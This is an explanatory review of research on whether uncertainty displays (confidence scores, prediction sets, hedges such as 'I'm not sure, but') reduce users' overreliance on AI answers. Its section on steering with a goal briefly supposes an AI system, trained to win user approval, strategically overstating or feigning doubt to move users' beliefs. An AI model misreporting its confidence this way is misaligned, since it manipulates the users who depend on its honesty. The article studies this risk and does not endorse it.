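# Does showing users an AI model's uncertainty protect them from being steered?

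## What it means to show uncertainty, and what would count as protection

An uncertainty display is any part of an AI system's output that indicates how likely the rest of it is to be wrong. A program that classifies skin lesions may print "82%" beside its answer. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose) may open a reply with "I'm not sure, but", or colour the words most likely to be mistaken. Many chatbots also show a permanent notice under the text box that the system makes errors. Designers add such displays because wrong answers tend to look exactly like right ones. If users could see where the system is uncertain, they might follow it less when it is wrong.

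Uncertainty displays are meant to prevent steering, which is moving a person's belief or choice toward the AI's position further than the evidence warrants. A person who accepts a well-supported answer that later turns out to be false was unlucky rather than steered. But accepting every answer because they all sound sure goes further than the evidence, even on questions where the answer happens to be right. A single question rarely shows which of these happened, so researchers count results over many questions.

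Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Trust is an attitude, usually reported on a questionnaire, while reliance is the act of taking the AI's answer as one's own. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist on distinguishing the two in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. People short of time, for example, rely on systems they distrust. Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Selective reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. Much of the literature calls this "appropriate reliance", a term that has no settled definition, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). A display can lower trust without changing a single decision. It can also reduce overreliance but make people's decisions worse overall, if the errors it adds by increasing underreliance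 outnumber the ones it prevents.

### Scores, hedges and where the numbers come from

A confidence score is a number beside an answer that gives the estimated chance that the answer is right. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "might" or "I'm not sure, but". Hedges fit naturally into conversation, but they are imprecise, and readers can take the same hedge to mean different probabilities. Numbers are also less precise than they look. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, that speakers round their percentages, and that a figure from a machine can suggest more precision than is justified.

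There are three ways to get a confidence score from a language model. One is to average the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it generates an answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, exp((1/m) Σ ln ℓᵢ), where m is the number of tokens and ℓᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.71. A simpler method is to ask the model for a number, which it generates like any other text. The third is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so the score is 0.6. None of these methods directly measures whether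 an answer is true, and a model with a settled misconception may repeat it in all ten samples and score 1.0.

### Two ways for a score to be good

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence should be correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers often group answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps. They call this average the expected calibration error.

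Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is an area under a curve, or AUC, and Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give it a plain reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher score. A value of 0.5 means the scores are useless for this purpose and 1 means they never put a wrong answer above a right one. (Cognitive scientists call this property metacognitive sensitivity.)

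A confidence score can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. Discrimination is perfect because the two groups never overlap, but calibration is very poor. A user who took the 99% at face value would accept every error. The opposite case is a system that is right on 70% of questions and prints "70%" beside each answer. Its calibration over those questions is exact, but the score doesn't help a user find the errors.

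The two faults also differ in how easily an engineer can fix them. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that calibration can often be corrected after training by mapping the raw scores onto better numbers. The 99% in the imaginary case could become 5%. But a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot separate answers that the original scores failed to separate. Separating them usually requires changing the model or its training.

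### The judge and the adviser

The standard experiment comes from psychologists' research on how people take advice from one another. They gave a "judge" a recommendation from an "adviser" and observed how the judge used it. Researchers have since put an AI in the adviser's place. A participant works through a series of questions to which the experimenter knows the answers, sees the AI's recommendation, and makes the final decision. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to groups, so that one group sees only the AI's answer and another sees the same answer with a score or a hedge. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the display.

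In the sequential form of the experiment, participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. In the concurrent form, they see the advice from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, favour the concurrent form because many real decisions have no unaided first step, and because people may cling to an answer they have already given. But in this form, a participant whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed the advice or may have thought the same all along. Because of this ambiguity, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance more narrowly, as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own.

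Two papers can both report "overreliance" but count different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, shows that two counting methods differ when a participant starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and keeps it. The traditional method counts this as overreliance, while a newer one leaves it out because the AI didn't change the participant's answer.

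Experimenters record several things besides agreement. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer after getting the advice. When the answer is a quantity, the weight of advice is how far people move from their first guess toward the AI's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. If someone first guesses 40, the AI estimates 60, and the final answer is 50, the weight is one half. Verification is checking the answer against an outside source, which chatbot users can do by clicking links or searching the web. A follow-up question to the same chatbot may be a sign of doubt, but it brings in no independent evidence.

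All this works best when the user has one answer to accept or refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it fits ordinary chatbot use poorly, since people talk with chatbots over many turns and may accept one paragraph of a reply and ignore the next.

### A hundred questions

Agreement alone measures how much people follow the AI, but not whether they should. Suppose users answer 100 questions with two options each, and the AI is right on 70 of them. They accept 63 of the 70 right answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one. Users do this 12 times, so they get 63 + 12 = 75 questions right.

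If a display makes users warier of everything and cuts their acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 percentage points, they accept 49 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and finish with 49 + 18 = 67 right. If a different display cuts acceptance of only the wrong answers by 20 points, they accept 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and finish with 63 + 18 = 81 right.

| Effect of the display | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Final decisions right |
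|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 63 | 18 | 81 | 75 |
| Acceptance falls 20 points on every answer | 49 | 12 | 61 | 67 |
| Acceptance falls 20 points on wrong answers only | 63 | 12 | 75 | 81 |
| Acceptance rises 10 points on every answer | 70 | 21 | 91 | 79 |

Both cautionary displays reduce overreliance from 18 cases to 12, so an experimenter who tested only responses to wrong advice would call them equally good. One who measured only total agreement would correctly say that the blanket display had the larger effect, but that display is the harmful one. With it, users avoid 6 errors but lose 14 correct answers, and they score below the 70 they would get by accepting all the advice.

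The last row shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. A display that makes people trust every answer more raises their score from 75 to 79 because this AI is right more often than not, but it also makes them accept more of its errors. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that accuracy can improve because people accept more of an AI's answers, even if their judgement is no better. Such users do better on these hundred questions but are less protected than before against an AI that is wrong more often.

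Signal detection theory, a set of tools for studying how people tell signal from noise, separates these effects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where the person and the AI at first disagree, but the calculation also works on plain acceptance rates. If H is the share of right answers that users accept and F is the share of wrong answers they accept, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well users tell good advice from bad. Their general reluctance to accept is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. In both formulas, z converts a proportion into units of the normal curve. Without a display, d′ is about 1.03. The display that works only on wrong answers raises it to 1.53, and the blanket display lowers it to 0.78.

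In the example, the blanket display makes people more cautious and also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it would fail even if it only made them more cautious. If d′ stays at 1.03 and caution alone lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 40%, acceptance of right answers falls to about 78%. Users then end up with roughly 73 right answers, still fewer than with no display.

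One objection to scoring people this way is that a user who accepts an answer with a 90% chance of being right is counted as overrelying if it turns out to be wrong, even though the user made no avoidable mistake. Guo and colleagues object that this scoring also treats a near toss-up and a glaring misjudgement as equal errors. They compare users with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into the part due to following the AI too much or too little overall and the part due to following it on the wrong occasions. This method needs more data than many experiments collect, including each person's unaided answers. Readers need at least separate figures for right and wrong advice.

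### What has to hold for a display to protect anyone

To raise users from 75 right answers to 81, a display has to make them doubt the AI's wrong answers while mostly leaving their trust in its right ones intact. This requires several conditions to hold at once. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) sets out a version of these conditions for a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The AI must identify its uncertainty and communicate it, and the person must recognise it and act on it. The same conditions apply well beyond puzzles.

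First, the model's internal confidence estimate has to discriminate between correct answers and errors. If it is as high for errors as for correct answers, no display based on it can identify the errors. Next, the user has to be shown the uncertainty. A model's token probabilities may be low while its prose sounds confident, and a user who sees only the prose won't know that the probabilities are low. Then the user has to notice the signal and interpret it roughly correctly. Some people will read "70%" as a reason to trust the answer and others as a warning, and users soon stop noticing a hedge that appears in every reply.

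Finally, the user needs a better option than the AI's answer. Li and Steyvers turn this into a rule for a person who wants to be right as often as possible. The person should follow the AI when its chance of being right, given its score, is at least as high as their own, and otherwise go with their own answer. If the scores are well calibrated, a person who is right 65% of the time should accept an answer scored at 80% and decline one scored at 60%. A person guessing between two options has a 50% chance of being right, and the AI's preferred option should never fall below that. The guesser should therefore always accept the AI's answer, so even a well-calibrated score makes no difference to what they should do. The comparison should use the person's accuracy on the questions the AI is unsure about, because someone who is right 65% of the time overall may be guessing on those.

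A user who cannot answer better than the AI from memory may still be able to check a source, ask a colleague or postpone the decision. Servajean and Servajean see reported uncertainty as useful here because people can focus their checking on the outputs that the system flags. Checking takes time, though, and some questions have no source that the user can consult.

A weakness in any one of the four conditions limits the protection. If each condition held for 80% of the wrong answers, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41%. False alarms on right answers would further reduce the benefit.

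### Mistakes and goals

The hundred questions are an example of steering by mistake, because the AI is sometimes wrong and nobody gains by it. In steering with a goal, the party that controls the message or the display aims to get the user to believe or do something in particular. That party might be a company that earns money when users buy, a campaigner who sets a chatbot to argue for a policy, or an AI system whose training rewarded it for winning users' approval. The goal need not be hostile; for example, a designer might alter the scores because people decide better with the altered ones.

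Ulmer and colleagues describe how, in human conversation, a speaker may choose the words most likely to have the desired effect, true or not, and may overstate or understate confidence for the same reason. Listeners try to guard against both honest error and deceit. Strategic misreporting means stating more or less confidence than one has in order to influence what the listener does. Feigned doubt is strategic misreporting that understates confidence. It can influence people because they may be more likely to believe a source on a large matter if it admits doubt on small ones.

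When a model's errors are honest, a more accurate estimate of its uncertainty makes a better display possible. When a party with a goal chooses what to show, it may only use the same estimate to find where showing slightly more or less confidence would influence the user most. Even scores that pass a calibration test can leave room for this.

A message that argues for a policy may contain no false statements, and there may be no right answer to check the user's belief against. Researchers then measure belief shift, which is how far a person's stated belief moves toward the AI's position after they read the AI's message, and belief switch, which is a change of side. Someone who goes from 40 to 55 on a 100-point agreement scale has shifted by 15 points and has also switched, because they crossed the midpoint. An uncertainty display that reduces these shifts makes people harder to persuade,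 but they may be no better off if it makes them resist sound arguments as much as unsound ones.

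## Confidence scores shown beside a prediction

The simplest uncertainty display is a number beside a prediction, from a model that isn't rewarded for what the user does with it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a much-cited early experiment on such scores. In it, 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, guessed whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many out of ten people who shared each fact earned that much. A model trained on the same census also made a prediction.

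After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more. For each case, they guessed first, then saw information from the model, then chose whether to submit their own guess or the model's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. The researchers varied three factors, which gave eight groups of nine people. Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar individuals. Half saw the model's prediction, while the other half had to decide whether to submit it without seeing it. Half worked with a version of the model that did not use marital status, and knew that they had this extra information.

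The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases came up more often than they would in a random sample. On this mix, the model was right 75% of the time and participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

The scores changed which predictions people followed. Participants who saw them switched to the model's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but scores between 50% and 80% made little difference. Participants who saw no scores switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence. The scores had the same effect even on people who handed cases to the model without seeing its predictions. In a follow-up, nine more people saw a chart of how each fact had contributed to the prediction instead of a score, and their rate of switching didn't vary with the model's confidence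 either. But people who saw scores gave final answers no more accurate than those of people who didn't, and no more accurate than the model alone. The researchers had expected person and model together to be more accurate than the model alone at least when its confidence was low, but they weren't.

### Why following the scores did not help

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that the participants and the model found the same cases hard. Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, though the gap narrowed where confidence was low. When confidence was high, the two seldom disagreed, so extra trust in the model changed few answers. When it was low, people who relied on their own guesses did no better than the model. The pair lacked complementary skills, which would have made each good at cases where the other was weak. Knowing the individual's marital status didn't give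 participants such an advantage, perhaps because the model lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without that fact.

A made-up case with 200 yes-or-no questions shows how much depends on this. On 100 of them, the model's score is 90% and it gets 90 right. On the other 100, its score is 60% and it gets 60 right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the model is right 75% of the time overall, as in the experiment. The model is paired separately with two people, each of whom gets 130 of the 200 right alone. Both take the model's answer when the score is 90% and keep their own when it is 60%, which seems sensible.

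| | Right on the 100 questions scored 90% | Right on the 100 questions scored 60% | Right overall (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Partner with the same weak spots, alone | 75 | 55 | 130 |
| Same partner, going by the score | 90 | 55 | 145 |
| Partner with different weak spots, alone | 55 | 75 | 130 |
| Same partner, going by the score | 90 | 75 | 165 |

The two partners have the same average skill and see the same confidence scores. The one who tends to make different mistakes from the model finishes 15 answers ahead of it, while the one who tends to make the same mistakes finishes five behind and would have done better to accept all of the model's answers.

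Even the partner with the same weak spots might gain a little from the scores, compared with overruling the model roughly at random. Suppose this partner's mistakes are independent of the model's within each group of 100. The model is then right in 75% of their disagreements on high-scored questions and 55% of those on low-scored ones. A partner who switches to the model's answer in ten more of the high-scored disagreements and ten fewer of the low-scored ones gains about five right answers and loses about one, a net gain of two percentage points over 200 questions. The 2020 experiment compared 1,440 decisions made with scores against 1,440 made without, and chance could easily shift the difference by a point or two. Its null result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence against a small one.

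### Confident accusations

People are so much worse than AI at some tasks that they should rarely overrule it. Lie detection may be one such task, since untrained people do no better than chance. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people ten short written statements each, some true and some lies, about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Each statement came with a verdict from an AI lie detector that the researchers had made up. The verdict was a position on a slider from −50 (surely a lie) to +50 (surely true), and participants answered on an identical slider. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other, and each group was told its detector's accuracy.

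Participants' answers landed further from the accurate detector's verdict as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was "lie". The researchers had predicted the opposite. On average, participants moved "lie" verdicts 19 points towards "true" and "true" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie". Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to presume honesty and because calling someone a liar carries social risks. Participants who thought they were better judges than the detector also moved further from its verdict.

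Distance on a slider is a poor measure of rejection, though, because it can grow with the detector's confidence even when a person ignores the detector. Someone who leaves every slider at +20, a mild presumption of honesty, ends up 25 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 65 points from a confident one at −45. For verdicts of truth at +5, +25 and +45, the distances are 15, 5 and 25, with no steady rise. Loconte and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured distance without regard to direction. It grew with confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of truth. People who recoil from confident accusations would produce that pattern, but so would people who simply give the detector too little weight.

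The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. The 89% detector's slider positions separated true statements from lies with an AUC of 0.90, but the people who saw them reached only 0.76. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the confidence information, because every participant saw it. The researchers also assigned confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one, and participants could not have become more accurate by heeding the difference. The results do show that people don't necessarily follow a prediction when its score is near the end of the scale.

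### Quiz teams, and knowing who is good at what

A trivia tournament came closer to providing the complementary skills that the income task lacked. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 experienced players in nine teams competed alongside 16 AI agents. Other entrants had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Writers had aimed the questions at known weaknesses of people and of AI. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers with confidence scores and short explanations, and then gave a final answer.

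The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. The final answers were more accurate than an AI agent picked at random (59.4%), and more accurate than a team would have been if it had always picked the better of its two agents (77.6%).

Confidence scores had little influence on teams' decisions to revise their answers. A researcher with trivia experience watched video of the games and coded the reasons teams gave for revising an answer when they had a real choice to make. In more than half of these cases, the two agents agreed with each other and the team took their shared answer. In the remaining cases, teams relied on their own knowledge about three-quarters of the time and were right in 91% of those decisions. They relied on the confidence scores in under 4% of the remaining cases, about 11 decisions, and were right in roughly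 half of those. Confidence also predicted only weakly whether a team would switch.

The teams were probably right to give the scores so little weight, because when answers conflicted, picking the most confident one worked about as well as chance. For example, when asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the agents, and their scores had no common scale, so a score can help separate one agent's good answers from its bad ones and still be useless for choosing between two agents.

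In another part of the game, teams had to decide before hearing a question whether to let an agent answer by itself or mute it, so they were delegating blindly, as in the income experiment. They relied mainly on the agent's recent accuracy, which also outweighed stated confidence in an earlier experiment that Poelitz and colleagues describe. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout, although they tended to mute too late. All these findings are observational. No team played without confidence scores, and an agent's more confident answers may also have come with better explanations.

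*'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which adding uncertainty displays to an AI's recommendations improved neither people's decisions nor their understanding of the AI. Combining the displays with guidance on what people and the AI system are each capable of made participants better at relying on themselves when that was the right thing to do, and improved joint performance to some extent. Skill with numbers didn't seem to explain who did well. In an exploratory analysis, the difficulty and type of case mattered more.

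In the income experiment, a low confidence score gave participants a reason to doubt the AI but no indication of whether they would do any better themselves. Guidance about the strengths of people and the AI helps with that judgment, which may be why the displays worked when combined with guidance but not alone.

### A list of answers in place of a score

A confidence score can warn people off an answer without offering another one, while a prediction set can give them alternatives. The set is a list of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It may hold a single answer when the model is confident, and it grows when the model is unsure.

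The usual method is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, an engineer takes examples with known answers that the model has not seen, say 99 of them, and for each one subtracts from 1 the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A probability of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3. For 90% coverage, the engineer takes the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for each new case contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph rated 0.60 cup, 0.25 bowl and 0.10 vase gets the set {cup, bowl}, and one rated 0.97 cup gets {cup}.

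The method works even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. But it requires new cases to come from the same source as the examples, and the 90% holds on average over many cases rather than for any particular one.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered trial with three tasks: naming objects photographed from awkward angles, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Participants got no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 answers in the three tasks. In all three, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three. People with conformal sets were not always faster than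 people without help.

Showing uncertainty produced a real gain, but over a weak alternative. The lists of three didn't include probabilities or show which answer the model ranked first. In the task with names, the model's first choice was right 91% of the time, but participants given three options couldn't tell which one it was. A conformal set with one entry identified it. No group in the trial saw the model's best answer with a confidence score, so the results don't show whether a conformal set works better than a score.

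An experiment from the same year did include that comparison. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people each labeled 16 photographs. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with 95% coverage. Four photographs were ordinary. The researchers had degraded the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost effects, which made the model much less accurate and its probabilities less reliable.

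People shown sets of possible labels did better on degraded photographs than people shown ranked predictions with probabilities, but no better on ordinary photographs, and in some comparisons worse. The model's probabilities were well calibrated on ordinary photographs, so replacing them with a set removed useful detail. On degraded photographs the probabilities could mislead, while the sets grew longer and most still contained the right label. The formal guarantee no longer applied to these sets, because the degraded photographs differed from the calibration examples. Long sets are harder to use, and even among 25,000 ordinary photographs, 1,179 had sets of more than 100 labels. Participants didn't notice where the sets had helped them. When asked what they would pay for each display, they valued the sets about the same as the others or slightly less.

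*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) contrasts prediction sets with calibrated probabilities and concludes that the best way for a person to use a set is underdefined. Someone who sees "80%" can compare it with their own chance of being right, but someone who sees {cup, bowl} doesn't know how the probability divides between the two, or how likely this particular set is to contain the answer.

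The value of a set therefore depends heavily on who reads it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers for tasks such as identifying plants from photographs: an expert who recognises the right answer whenever the set contains it, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If a set of five contains the right species, the expert always finds it and the guesser finds it one time in five. Lengthening a set to make it more likely to contain the right answer can only help the expert, but it can hurt the guesser. Complementary skill matters as much here as it did with scores, because the model narrows the options and the person has to know enough to tell the remaining ones apart.

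Other researchers have moved some decisions about prediction sets from people to a program. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the set for each image to choose which of several people's labels to count. In simulations with real human labels, this worked better than simpler ways of choosing. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses records of how people labelled noisy images with and without a set to learn when to show one.

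### When a score improves decisions

Let a(s) be the AI's accuracy on cases with score s, and h(s) the person's unaided accuracy on the same cases. Under Li and Steyvers's rule, a person overrules the AI only where h(s) is higher than a(s). On those cases, their accuracy is h(s) − a(s) higher than if they had accepted every prediction, and on the rest it is the same. If h(s) never exceeds a(s), as seems to have been true of the income task, a person who goes by the score alone cannot be more accurate than the AI.

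*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review of many experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. Gains were more likely where people outperformed the AI. There is also more room for improvement when a question has many possible answers. A calibrated model's preferred answer is right at least half the time when there are two options, but an unsure model choosing among eight may be right only a quarter of the time, and a moderately skilled person can beat that.

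People may not benefit from confidence scores even where there is something to gain. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People working alone got 24.6% right, while the groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The highest-scoring group also saw the AI's probability for every option, but with 20 people per group, its lead over the group that saw only the answer could easily have been due to chance.

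The researchers then applied a mechanical rule to the responses of the group that saw the probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It scored 69.5%, higher than the participants or the AI, using the same probabilities the participants had seen. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

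The rule made better decisions than participants because it accepted more of the AI's right answers (95%, compared with their 76%). It corrected slightly fewer of the AI's wrong answers (31.2%, compared with 37.5%). By the measure in the opening section, Cohen and colleagues' rule therefore improved decisions but slightly increased overreliance. An alternative is to leave the choice with people and adjust the confidence scores they see so that their usual reactions lead to better choices.

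Accuracy can also rise because people trust the AI indiscriminately, as in the last row of the opening section's table. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive text, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Showing people the AI's overall accuracy or explanations of its predictions improved their decisions, but also made them more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, almost anything that leads them to accept more of its answers will improve their results.

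People's opinions of a display do little to distinguish these cases. In the puzzle experiment, participants rated the probabilities 4.5 out of 5 for trust on average, and found them clearer than either kind of explanation. When the same researchers switched to logic questions from the US law school admission test, people who saw probabilities still rated them 4.0 for trust, but got 47% of the questions right. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and the AI alone got 60%.

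## Answers that begin "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can express doubt in the same sentence as its answer, without a number or a list. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps people looking up medical facts. In their pre-registered experiment, 404 participants from Mechanical Turk each worked through eight yes-or-no questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. They could use any source they liked.

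The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. One group of 114 people had no AI. The others saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. They chose four right answers and four wrong ones, so someone who always agreed with the AI would be right half the time. For 104 people, every answer opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For 92 people, half the answers opened instead with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the remaining 94, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same for all three AI groups.

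Kim and colleagues deliberately assigned hedges to answers at random. A hedged answer was therefore no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, so the hedges had no discrimination, in the sense used in the opening section. This design let the researchers study how people react to hedges on both right and wrong answers without assuming that a model hedges more often when it is wrong.

| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
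|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Right where the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Right where the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Reported reading the linked sources | n/a | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% |
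| Reported searching the web | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

(These are estimates from statistical models that the researchers fitted separately, so the overall accuracy figures are not exact averages of the two rows below them.)

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points, raised accuracy by about 9, and lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but chance could explain them.

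The group without AI did best, but half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who saw a wrong answer with no hedge got the question right only half as often as people who had no AI, and first-person hedges reversed a little under half of that loss in accuracy. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right on 90% of questions, the rates in the table would give about 77% right without AI, 83% with unhedged answers and 86% with first-person hedges. The AI would then help, and the hedges would add only three points. People would probably check a more accurate system less, though, so the real figures could differ.

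### Selective reliance or a general drop

People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers, and people who saw first-person hedges accepted 52%. Acceptance of right answers didn't fall; it was 88.5% without hedges and 90.2% with them.

That looks like selective reliance, and the signal detection measure from the opening section supports this reading. The ability to tell good advice from bad, d′, comes to about 0.76 for the group without hedges and 1.24 for the one with first-person hedges. If the hedges had only made people more cautious, leaving d′ at 0.76, the same fall in overreliance would have cut acceptance of right answers to about 79%. Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory, and it rests on only four right answers and four wrong ones, so the exact sizes are not very reliable.

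But users can't learn which answers are wrong from hedges placed at random, so it is odd that such hedges should produce selective reliance. A second breakdown by Kim and colleagues, which compares the hedged and unhedged answers that the same group saw, helps explain this.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
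| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Hedging made people warier of both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. In the first-person group, accuracy was 73.6% on unhedged questions and 75.7% on hedged ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the impersonal group, it was 69.4% on unhedged questions and 70.3% on hedged ones.

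People who saw first-person hedges also did well on answers with no hedge, accepting fewer of the wrong ones than people who never saw a hedge, so most of the nine-point gain was not specific to the hedged answers. The most likely explanation is that seeing a few hedged answers made them more careful with all of the system's answers. Unlike mere suspicion, care leads people to reject mainly wrong answers, because a person who checks a right answer usually keeps it.

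The evidence that people actually checked more when the AI hedged is patchy. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. Thirteen participants across the two hedged groups wrote that the AI's uncertainty had led them to search, and eleven wrote that it had led them to the links. But differences in checking between the groups were not significant, and the groups that saw hedges spent no longer per question than the group that didn't. In the raw click data, people clicked a link on about a third of questions, but they reported using the linked sources on about two-thirds. One participant explained that reading a link's title was enough if it agreed with the AI.

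It is also unclear how long this caution would last. With only eight questions, people had little chance to discover that the hedges meant nothing. Over months of use, they might learn to ignore the hedges or might stop using the system.

Hedges can help more when they appear only on errors. In the puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues knew which of the AI's contributions were wrong and hedged only those. Acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones went from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. People still accepted a third of the errors even with perfectly placed hedges, and a real model has to place its hedges without being told which of its contributions are wrong.

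### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues' results are weaker evidence than they first appear that an AI should say "I" when it is unsure. First-person hedges had a significant effect on agreement and accuracy and impersonal ones didn't, but a direct comparison of the two found no significant difference on either measure. On individual answers, impersonal hedges had the larger effect. They cut agreement with the hedged answer from 84.7% to 70.9%, a significant drop, while first-person hedges cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

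The one clear difference between the two wordings was in how much people wanted to use the system. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 2.91 in the first-person group, 3.36 in the impersonal group and 3.25 in the group without hedges. One participant who saw first-person hedges called the system "very non-committal". A company would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the impersonal wording, even if the first-person wording protected users better.

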